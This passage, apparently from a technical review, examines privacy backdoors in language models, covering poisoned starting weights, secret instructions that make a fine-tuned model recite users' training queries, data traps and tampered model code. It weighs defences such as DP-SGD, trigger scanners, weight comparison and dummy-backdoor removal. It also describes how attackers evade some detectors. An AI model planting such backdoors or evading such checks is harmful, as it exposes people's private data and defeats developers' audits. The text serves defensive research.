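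Ignoring $\delta$, an attacker with a false positive rate of 0.01% can identify at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times that percentage of members. This limit is 0.027% with a budget of 1, where $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2.72, and 29.8% with a budget of 8, where $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2,981.

For large budgets this formula can give a limit above 100%. A second limit comes from applying the definition to the models for which the attacker says no, with the two datasets swapped:

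$$\text{TPR}\;\le\;1-e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\text{FPR}-\delta).$$

The table gives whichever limit is lower, again ignoring $\delta$.

| Privacy budget $\varepsilon$ | Highest possible TPR at 0.01% FPR | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.011% | 1.05% |
| 1 | 0.027% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 0.55% | 54.6% |
| 8 | 29.8% | 99.97% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Using poisoned weights, Wen and colleagues identified 87.4% of members at a 1% false positive rate. A privacy budget $\varepsilon$ below about 4.5 would rule out that result for a record that occurs once. But the definition of differential privacy covers the removal of only one record at a time. If a record occurs $k$ times, removing every copy means applying the inequality $k$ times, and the factor grows from $e^{\varepsilon}$ to $e^{k\varepsilon}$. Wen and colleagues' canaries occurred ten times each, so the budget would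 have to be below about 0.45.

The same reasoning gives a limit on data extraction. A model that has never seen a particular ten-digit phone number might write it in one of every ten billion outputs. With a privacy budget of 8, training on the number once can raise that to at most three in ten million, plus $\delta$. Here $\delta$ is the larger term, so the limit is about one in 100,000.

### How DP-SGD works

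DP-SGD changes the ordinary training step in two ways. For each step, the program picks every record with probability $q$ and computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each record it picked. It shortens any gradient longer than a set length $C$, which researchers call clipping, and adds random noise to the total:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\eta}{q|D|}\left(\sum_i g_i\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\Big)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right).$$

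For example, the gradient $(3,4)$ has length 5. If the clipping limit $C$ is 1, clipping reduces it to $(0.6,0.8)$, which has the same direction but length 1. After clipping, no record can change the summed gradient by more than $C$, however unusual the record is. The noise on each weight has a standard deviation of $\sigma C$, so it partly hides whether any one record was used. Picking records at random also helps, because the attacker doesn't know which steps used the record.

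Every training step uses some of the privacy budget. In Feng and Tramèr's experiments, with the noise setting $\sigma$ fixed at 1, three passes through the data used a budget of 1, 27 passes used 3, and 156 passes used 8.

### Why untrusted weights make loose budgets unsafe

The privacy proof for DP-SGD covers even the extreme case where one weight changes only when a particular record is present and the attacker sees every noisy update. Real models don't normally behave this way, and most attackers see only the finished model. Developers have therefore assumed that the actual leakage is much lower than the privacy budget allows, and some have accepted loose budgets. Feng and Tramèr cite a production federated learning system with a budget above 8.

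They showed that a publisher can build most of the bad case into the starting weights. They did this with the reserved unit from their membership test, which responds only to one chosen record. After clipping, at least 97% of that record's gradient falls on the unit's weights. Those weights then hold a running total of the record's contributions plus noise, and the attacker can work out this noisy total from the model's scores.

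In the run with a budget of 8, training took about 15,600 steps and used the chosen record about 156 times. With $C$ set to 1, the record added about 156 to the total. Random noise partly cancels out, so its standard deviation grew only to $\sqrt{15{,}600}$, or about 125. The record therefore shifted the total by 1.25 standard deviations. In the run with a budget of 3, the shift was about half a standard deviation.

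Feng and Tramèr used distributions like these to calculate the smallest budget consistent with what the attacker can learn. This was 64% of the official budget when the official budget was 1, and 72% or 73% when the official budget was 3, 5 or 8. An attacker who sees only the final model can thus use most of the leakage that the proof allows.

A shift of 1.25 standard deviations identifies about 14% of members at a 1% false positive rate and about 0.7% at 0.01%, which is less than the percentages in the table above. The budget describes the worst case over all false positive rates, and in this attack the worst case is at a rate of around one in ten million. Even so, 14% is far more than the 1% that guessing would give. A developer who picked a budget of 8 believing that the real figure was close to zero would be wrong if an attacker supplied the weights.

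Freezing the lower layers of an image classifier made the backdoor easier to build and analyse, but nobody has shown the same for a language model.

DP-SGD should work much better against Feng and Tramèr's data traps, although they didn't test it. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. If clipping limits the whole gradient to length 1, a typical value in it is about 0.018, while each step adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every weight. A membership test can combine evidence from many weights, but to recover the picture, an attacker needs each value separately.

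### What happened in tests

Differential privacy stopped almost all of the leak in the secret-instruction attack, but it also prevented most of the learning. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 mathematics problems, then tested it on 500 others.

| Privacy budget $\varepsilon$ | Average match ratio | Best match ratio in ten outputs | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
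| No differential privacy | 50.9% | 83.0% | 14.0% |
| 100 | 1.3% | 4.2% | 4.6% |
| 50 | 1.2% | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| 16 | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| 8 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 0.9% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

A privacy budget of 100 gives no meaningful guarantee, since the factor it allows, $e^{100}$, is a number with 44 digits. The protection in that row was measured against one attack, and weights that an attacker designed with DP-SGD in mind might leak more.

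The loss of accuracy is probably not typical of private training. Raising the privacy budget from 4 to 100 allows much less noise but recovered only a little accuracy, which suggests that the training settings were part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues don't report adjusting the learning rate for DP-SGD, whereas Feng and Tramèr used a rate ten times higher for their tightest budget than for their loosest. Zhang and colleagues also don't give a score for the model before fine-tuning, so it isn't clear whether private training improved it at all. DP-SGD increased memory use and training time by about half.

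Rashid and colleagues tested differential privacy against starting weights they had poisoned by unlearning noisy copies. They don't say which model they used in this test. Their membership figures for the poisoned model come from comparing it with the original pretrained model, while those for the untampered model come from the plain loss.

| | No differential privacy | $\varepsilon=50$ | $\varepsilon=10$ |
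|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, untampered | 67.5 | 96.8 | 101.1 |
| Membership AUC, untampered | 0.682 | 0.516 | 0.506 |
| Membership AUC, poisoned | 0.862 | 0.640 | 0.612 |
| Records extracted out of 500, untampered | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Records extracted out of 500, poisoned | 19 | 5 | 4 |

With DP-SGD, the poisoned model still leaked more than the untampered one, but the difference was too small to help an attacker much. At a 1% false positive rate and a privacy budget of 10, the best test identified 3.2% of members on a poisoned model and 2.6% on the untampered model. Prediction error rose by about half at that budget, and Rashid and colleagues call the resulting models almost unusable. Tightening the budget from 50 to 10 changed very little, so most of the added error came from using DP-SGD at all.

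### Did tampered code get past DP-SGD?

The first version of Li and colleagues' study of tampered model code contradicts itself about DP-SGD. The abstract lists DP-SGD among the defences that the attack can bypass, but in the results, DP-SGD with a privacy budget of 5 reduced the share of secrets recovered from 98.38% to zero. The later version no longer mentions DP-SGD in the abstract. It reports that a budget of 4 also reduced recovery to zero, but lost more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

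Li and colleagues point out that an instruction-tuned model can score well on programming after private fine-tuning simply because it could program before, which can hide the performance lost to differential privacy. A base model has to learn the skill from the private data, so its score shows whether fine-tuning still works. In the first version of their paper, they report that a base model learned almost nothing under DP-SGD, but the table has placeholders where those scores should be.

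The authors also say that malicious code could switch off DP-SGD during training. They didn't test this, but the concern is reasonable because the attacker's code runs in the same program as the developer's protection.

Even when a model is trained with DP-SGD, the mathematical guarantee may not cover this attack. The proof assumes that a record affects only its own gradient, in the steps that use it. Li and colleagues' code replays a secret alongside other people's records, so one person's secret can affect many gradients, and clipping each gradient separately no longer limits the secret's total effect. The noise was enough to stop the attack in these tests, but a developer who runs untrusted code shouldn't rely on the calculated privacy budget.

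### Extraction with a budget of 0.05

In *PreCurious*, Liu and colleagues report extracting specific email addresses from a model trained with a privacy budget of only 0.05. They used prepared starting weights and a copy of the private data with the sensitive details masked but the surrounding text intact. Three addresses had exposure scores high enough to count as extracted, compared with none when training began from ordinary weights.

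This doesn't break the guarantee. With a privacy budget $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.05, so training on one record can make any result at most 5% more likely, apart from $\delta$. If an attacker could already guess an address 20% of the time from the surrounding text and the company's usual address format, training on one email that contains the address could raise this to about 21%. If the attacker does much better than that, the information must have come from somewhere other than that email.

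Private information could still leak from several sources. The sanitised copy was made from the private data without differential privacy, so the privacy budget doesn't account for what the copy reveals. The publisher also trained the starting weights on similar emails, which can teach a model how addresses relate to names. An address may also occur in many emails, which raises its effective budget to 1 if it occurs in 20 emails and to 5 if it occurs in 100.

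The comparison between three addresses and none shows what the prepared weights added. To measure what the private emails added, a researcher would have to train twice from the same prepared weights, leaving the target addresses out of the data in one run.

Differential privacy limits what an attacker gains from one record's presence in training, but an attacker may still be able to work out the record's contents by other means. In a later poster on the same work, Liu and colleagues report that differential privacy lowered the overall membership risk, and advise caution about releasing sanitised data.

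### Cheaper measures

Several other measures are less demanding, but each works against only some of the attacks. In the table, "tested" means researchers measured the effect on that kind of attack. The other entries follow from how the attacks work.

| Measure | Secret instruction | Poisoned starting weights | Data traps | Tampered model code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loss on user queries | Stops most of the leak (tested) | Doesn't apply to plain text | Little effect | Little effect |
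| Removing secrets | Protects only the deleted text | Protects only the deleted text | Protects only the deleted text | Should stop theft of the deleted secrets |
| Removing duplicates | Unknown | Reduces the leak (tested) | Little effect | Little effect |
| Fewer passes through the data | Reduces the leak (tested) | Reduces the leak, but a publisher can plan for it (tested) | Little effect | Unknown |
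| Trusted weights | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | No effect |
| Trusted code | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops it |

Leaving user queries out of the loss is the best first step for anyone fine-tuning a chat model, since it usually means changing one setting. It doesn't protect private details in the responses, such as a doctor's answer that repeats a patient's diagnosis. It also wouldn't stop Li and colleagues' attack, because the tampered code makes its own training examples from the secrets it finds in the queries.

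Removing secrets before training is the more direct protection against that attack, and Li and colleagues recommend it. Their detection rules give some idea of how well automatic cleaning might work. On unfamiliar emails, they found 99.0% of email addresses, 98.6% of phone numbers, 95.7% of credentials and 92.7% of postal addresses. A developer could use similar rules to delete these details, though false alarms would also remove harmless text. Cleaning leaves the rest of each record, so a query about an unusual illness could still identify the person who wrote it.

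Removing duplicates also makes a differential privacy budget more meaningful, because the guarantee weakens with every copy. However, neither deduplication nor weight decay, a common training setting that keeps weights small, stopped Liu and colleagues' attack.

Training for longer doesn't wash out the secret instruction. Zhang and colleagues measured the leak from a backdoored Qwen2.5-7B after each pass through the Dolly data. The average match ratio was 10.5% after one pass, 18.1% after three, 44.2% after five and 62.9% after ten, with little increase after the eighth. (Their main experiment, also with five passes, gave 29.8%. The learning rate may have fallen faster in the shorter run.)

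Stopping after one or two passes would therefore prevent much of this leak, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how well the model performed its task at each point. A publisher can also prepare for a fixed stopping rule, as Liu and colleagues did by weakening the starting model so that it needed more training. They recommend watching for memorisation during training, even if the usual validation scores look normal. One sign is a growing gap between the loss on training records and on similar held-back records. Stopping early would not prevent data traps, because they need only one pass.

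Using trusted weights and code keeps the attacker out rather than limiting how much data leaks. Developers need both, because clean weights don't protect data if the code that loads them is malicious, and standard library code will run poisoned weights without any warning. Li and colleagues recommend refusing remote model code by default.

A developer who chooses a reputable publisher may still download the model from someone else. Liu and colleagues warn that a developer might mistype a model's name, install a fake newer version of a package, or download from a repository that an attacker has taken over. Checking the file against a fingerprint that the original publisher released through a separate channel would catch all three. The check would not reduce what an untampered model memorises, or protect against poisoned text already in the developer's own data.

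## Finding and removing backdoors that leak data

A matching fingerprint shows only that a file is the one its publisher released. If the publisher planted the backdoor, the developer has to examine the model itself without knowing the trigger. Guessing the trigger won't work, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 125 trillion phrases of three tokens. Three methods published in 2026 avoid guessing by looking for traces a backdoor leaves in the model, or by trying to remove it without finding the trigger. They work well in tests on ordinary backdoors, but their creators didn't test any of them on one that leaks private data.

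### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, including the trigger, so a defender can look for the trigger by extracting memorised data from the model.

The scanner gives the model only the chat markers that come before a user's message, much as Barbero and colleagues did to extract alignment data. It collects 510 continuations, varying how randomly the model picks its words. With the main test backdoor, 54% to 95% of these outputs contained the trigger on average, depending on the type of model. The scanner then groups outputs that share short strings of characters, takes the largest group, and keeps the strings that appear in at least a third of its outputs.

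To find the trigger among these strings, it puts each candidate phrase $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ from a set $P$ and calculates a score:

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\Big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big].$$

A low score suggests a trigger. The three parts measure different effects, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set how much each one counts:

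- $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much attention flows from the prompt to the candidate phrase. It is low for a real trigger, because the backdoored models processed the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
- $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. It falls when a trigger forces a particular answer. Extra penalties rule out phrases that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.
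- $L_{\text{div}}$ measures how probable the model's normal answer remains. If a word in that answer has a probability of 0.9 without the phrase and 0.001 with it, the logarithm drops from about −0.1 to −6.9, which lowers the score.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidate triggers. If the payload is a fixed output, it runs the model on 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without each candidate. It scores the answers' similarity to one another from 0 to 1, and flags the model if a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5. For a backdoor that inserts security flaws into code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed programs.

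An approximate trigger often activates a backdoor. In the smallest model, single tokens from the trigger activate it about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger can activate a backdoor.

The main test used 41 models that repeated a hostile sentence when the trigger appeared. Bullwinkel and colleagues had backdoored 39 of them and downloaded the other two.

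| Model | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Downloaded from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models, or 88%. In three of the five misses, it selected part of the hostile sentence instead of the trigger, and in the other two the trigger was never on its list of candidates. It also detected five of six models with the code backdoor.

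None of the 13 clean models set off a false alarm, although one came close. With so few models, the actual rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 20%, which would matter to anyone scanning a whole repository.

The test backdoors were also easy to extract. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the hostile-sentence backdoor contained the trigger, so it appeared about 1,300 times in each pass through the data. If an attacker contributed a few hundred documents to a large training set, the model might memorize the trigger much less strongly.

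### Reading a trigger from the weights

The scanner has to run a model that may be malicious, whereas the method Khilar published in November 2026 reads only the suspect model's weights. But this method also needs the original model that the suspect started from, and about five clean models fine-tuned from the same original. The clean models can be trained on a different task.

Subtracting a trusted model's weights from the suspect's gives the change $\Delta W$. If fine-tuning taught the suspect to respond to a particular token, the early layers that read this token should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. Khilar runs the original model to get the token's internal representation $x_k$, then measures the size of the effect:

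$$\sigma(k)=\lVert \Delta W\,x_k\rVert,\qquad z(k)=\frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}.$$

Here $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the average and standard deviation of the same measurement across the clean models. If a common word has an effect of 5.0 in the suspect model, and the clean models average 4.9 with a standard deviation of 0.2, its score is only 0.5. A trigger token with an effect of 3.0 scores 10 if the clean models average 1.0 with the same standard deviation.

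This comparison is essential because any fine-tuning tends to affect some tokens more than others. The uncorrected measurements from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar tested three backdoors both ways, and found every trigger with the corrected score and none with the uncorrected one.

The method outputs the token with the highest score, and the auditor then tries phrases that contain it. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, this token was part of the trigger. Two of six clean models trained with a different learning rate caused false alarms, but adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both.

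Once the auditor has the token, a simple remedy is to delete it from incoming prompts. In six models, this reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to an average of 5%, slightly better than editing the weights. In a separate test, one more pass of fine-tuning on clean data left the success rate at 99%.

The method failed against attackers who prepared for it. It found none of the triggers in 16 models whose attacker had kept the backdoor out of the scanned layers and disguised the gap. It also failed on all eight models whose attacker had trained the backdoor to keep the detection score low. These eight backdoors still worked every time, and the models answered ordinary questions as well as before.

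It is also unclear whether the method works on models of a practical size. Khilar tested the full method on models with at most 500 million weights. Khilar also cites a different weight-based detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

People who download a model typically can't compare it with the original weights, according to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026). If a malicious publisher trained the model from scratch, there is no clean original to compare it with.

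Khilar tested only one payload, the false agreement in the capital-city quiz. But the method doesn't depend on what the backdoor outputs, so it might find an unusual word in a secret instruction used to recall private data. It is probably less suited to Back-Reveal, whose triggers are combinations of topic words, because Khilar says the method works least well on triggers made of common tokens.

### Planting a second backdoor and removing it

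In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) plant a dummy backdoor with a trigger they know, then train the model to behave properly when that trigger appears. If the dummy relies on the same internal changes as the unknown backdoor, removing the dummy should also weaken the unknown one, without any search for its trigger.

To check whether backdoors share such changes, they measured how different triggers altered a model's activations. In the middle and later layers, the changes had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and usually 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types. All these backdoors had the same payload, which was to comply with harmful requests.

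The defence uses 200 examples to plant the dummy, 200 ordinary refusals to preserve the model's safety training, and 200 more examples to remove the dummy. With LoRA, the whole process took less than nine minutes on one GPU. In the table, attack success is the percentage of requests the model didn't refuse, out of 99 harmful requests containing the unknown trigger. The quality score is GPT-4o's rating, out of 10, of the model's helpfulness on MT-Bench.

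| Model | Unknown trigger | Attack success before | Attack success after | Quality before | Quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random string | 83.8 | 1.0 | 5.30 | 5.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Writing style | 92.9 | 7.1 | 5.21 | 5.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sentence structure | 77.8 | 2.0 | 5.04 | 5.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random string | 84.8 | 1.0 | 5.22 | 5.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Writing style | 87.9 | 3.0 | 5.05 | 5.19 |
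| Qwen2.5-7B | Sentence structure | 74.7 | 1.0 | 5.16 | 5.34 |
| Mistral-7B | Random string | 77.8 | 0.0 | 4.63 | 4.04 |
| Mistral-7B | Writing style | 86.9 | 1.0 | 4.58 | 4.04 |
| Mistral-7B | Sentence structure | 54.5 | 0.0 | 4.60 | 4.16 |

The defence nearly eliminated the unknown backdoor in every case, although Mistral's quality score fell by about a tenth. Training the Llama model directly on refusals was much less effective, leaving attack success at 57.6%, 87.9% and 24.2% for the three triggers.

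However, the defender has to know what the unknown backdoor does. When the dummy backdoor made the model insult users and the unknown one made it comply with harmful requests, removing the dummy left the attack success rate at 61.6% for Llama, 48.5% for Qwen and 83.8% for Mistral.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found that removing one backdoor sometimes suppresses others with different payloads. They studied eight backdoors in models from three families, removing one at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German, or one that changed its capitalisation, also suppressed a backdoor that switched the output to French. But removing the other types had almost no effect on the two backdoors that produced a fixed sentence. Training on clean text alone had no effect on any of the backdoors.

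Neither study included a backdoor that leaks data. The closest test is probably Huang, Puri and colleagues' experiment with tool-using assistants, where installing a second backdoor removed only about half of the original backdoors.

A developer worried about the secret instruction could plant a dummy backdoor that makes the model recite training queries, then remove it in the hope of removing the real one too. This might work if both backdoors make the model write in its answer what it would normally predict in the user's turn. Nobody seems to have tried it. Back-Reveal would probably need a different dummy, because its payload is a tool call.

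### The mismatch with privacy backdoors

The payloads in these tests, such as a hostile sentence or a flawed program, are easy to recognise. But when a secret instruction makes a model reproduce its fine-tuning data, the output differs for each victim and often for each attempt.

In the secret-instruction attack, the publisher trained the model on thousands of examples that repeated nearly the same instruction, so Microsoft's scanner might still recover that instruction when it extracts the model's training data. But the scanner's final test looks for unusually similar answers, so it would probably miss a backdoor that outputs varied user queries. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that others could design different scoring functions. One for privacy could look for answers that read like users' questions, or for unexpected tool calls.

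*Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes another leak with no fixed output. The researchers fine-tuned four models to be proactively helpful when a trigger word appeared and to behave normally otherwise. The models protected private information on ordinary inputs but leaked more of it when the trigger appeared. The leaked details came from whatever situation the model was handling, so a scanner had no particular sentence to find.

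In a post about their benchmark of backdoored models, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that a defender can't find a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective. Models already contain many harmless rules that act like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when asked to, so a search for any such rule would produce a lot of false alarms. Khilar's method found triggers without being given the payload, at least in small models, which suggests that the claim is too strong. But knowing the objective does help an auditor decide whether a suspicious phrase matters.

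Finding a backdoor's exact trigger can be difficult. Hughes and colleagues searched for prompts that made backdoored models stop refusing harmful requests. The search found general ways around the refusals but never the planted trigger. A method that also measured how sharply each token disrupted the weights behind refusal found the trigger 42% of the time.

Poisoned starting weights and data traps may have no trigger phrase. Planting and removing a dummy trigger would not directly address either one, and a scanner that looks for suspicious phrases could miss both.

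### Probing for the secret instruction

Zhang and colleagues tested a defence specific to their own secret-instruction attack. A developer who doesn't know the secret instruction can still ask the model, in different words, to reveal its training queries. If the model reveals far more than an untampered model does, it probably has a backdoor.

The test used Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on Dolly. One version of the backdoor used an ordinary request as its secret instruction, and the other used an arbitrary string of letters. The probe was an ordinary request with a similar meaning but different wording.

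| Model | Instruction given | Average match ratio | Queries recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untampered | Natural secret instruction | 13.4% | 9.1% |
| Untampered | Probe | 11.5% | 4.6% |
| Backdoor with a natural instruction | Its own instruction | 29.8% | 39.6% |
| Backdoor with a natural instruction | Probe | 17.6% | 26.7% |
| Backdoor with an arbitrary instruction | Its own instruction | 23.4% | 35.9% |
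| Backdoor with an arbitrary instruction | Probe | 11.2% | 6.2% |

The probe exposed the naturally worded backdoor, recovering almost six times as many queries as it did from the untampered model. It missed the arbitrary one, which gave nearly the same result as no backdoor, so a low score on this test is not evidence that a model is safe.

To use the test, the developer also needs an untampered model fine-tuned on the same data, since a recovery rate of 6% means little without a baseline.

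Zhang and colleagues argue that most backdoor defences don't apply to their attack, though they didn't test them. They rule out filters that discard improbable inputs, because the publisher's ordinary training data doesn't contain the trigger. But the attacker still has to send the instruction to the live service, where a meaningless string might stand out. A filter there could therefore complement probing, which works better on naturally worded instructions, but the combination is untested.

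### Checks before fine-tuning, before release and in use

Before fine-tuning, a developer can scan the downloaded model and, if a trusted original is available, compare the weights. The developer can also measure the downloaded model's loss on the private records. A model that predicts a few of them almost perfectly may have memorised them before release, as Wen and colleagues' poisoned language models had. Such low loss could also have an innocent cause, such as a record containing famous or widely copied text. The check would miss a model prepared as in Liu and colleagues' attack, where the publisher had none of the private records.

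A model can also pass these checks and change later. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning was the trigger. Checking the weights doesn't detect tampering with the model's code.

Removing secrets from the data first helps, but it never catches everything. In their study of tampered model code, Li and colleagues note that Canadian regulators found sensitive information in conversations used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite filtering and human review.

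The most informative check before release is probably to repeat the fine-tuning from a model the developer trusts, with the same canaries in the data, and compare how much the two models leak. A model fine-tuned from poisoned weights should leak more about the canaries, even if the weights have no trigger. The comparison requires a second training run and a trusted model of about the same size and ability. It would miss a secret instruction that none of the test prompts resembled. It could also miss a data trap, because a trap may record a few real examples and none of the canaries.

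Unlike an outside auditor, the developer has a copy of the private data, so once the model is in use, the service can compare each answer with the training queries and block close matches, whatever instruction produced them. Zhang and colleagues list this kind of output filter as future research. The filter would miss paraphrases and short fragments, and it wouldn't stop membership inference from probabilities or recognise a current user's details.

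For agents, the developer has to check tool calls as well as answers. A service could flag any agent that reads session memory and then contacts an unfamiliar address. Zhang and Pei used a similar test to count successful attacks. Some legitimate tasks would trigger false alarms. A filter that searched requests only for a user's name in plain text could miss encoded data. Monitoring tool calls would also miss secrets hidden in the wording of a report and data that moves between customers in a batch, which requires a separate information-flow check.
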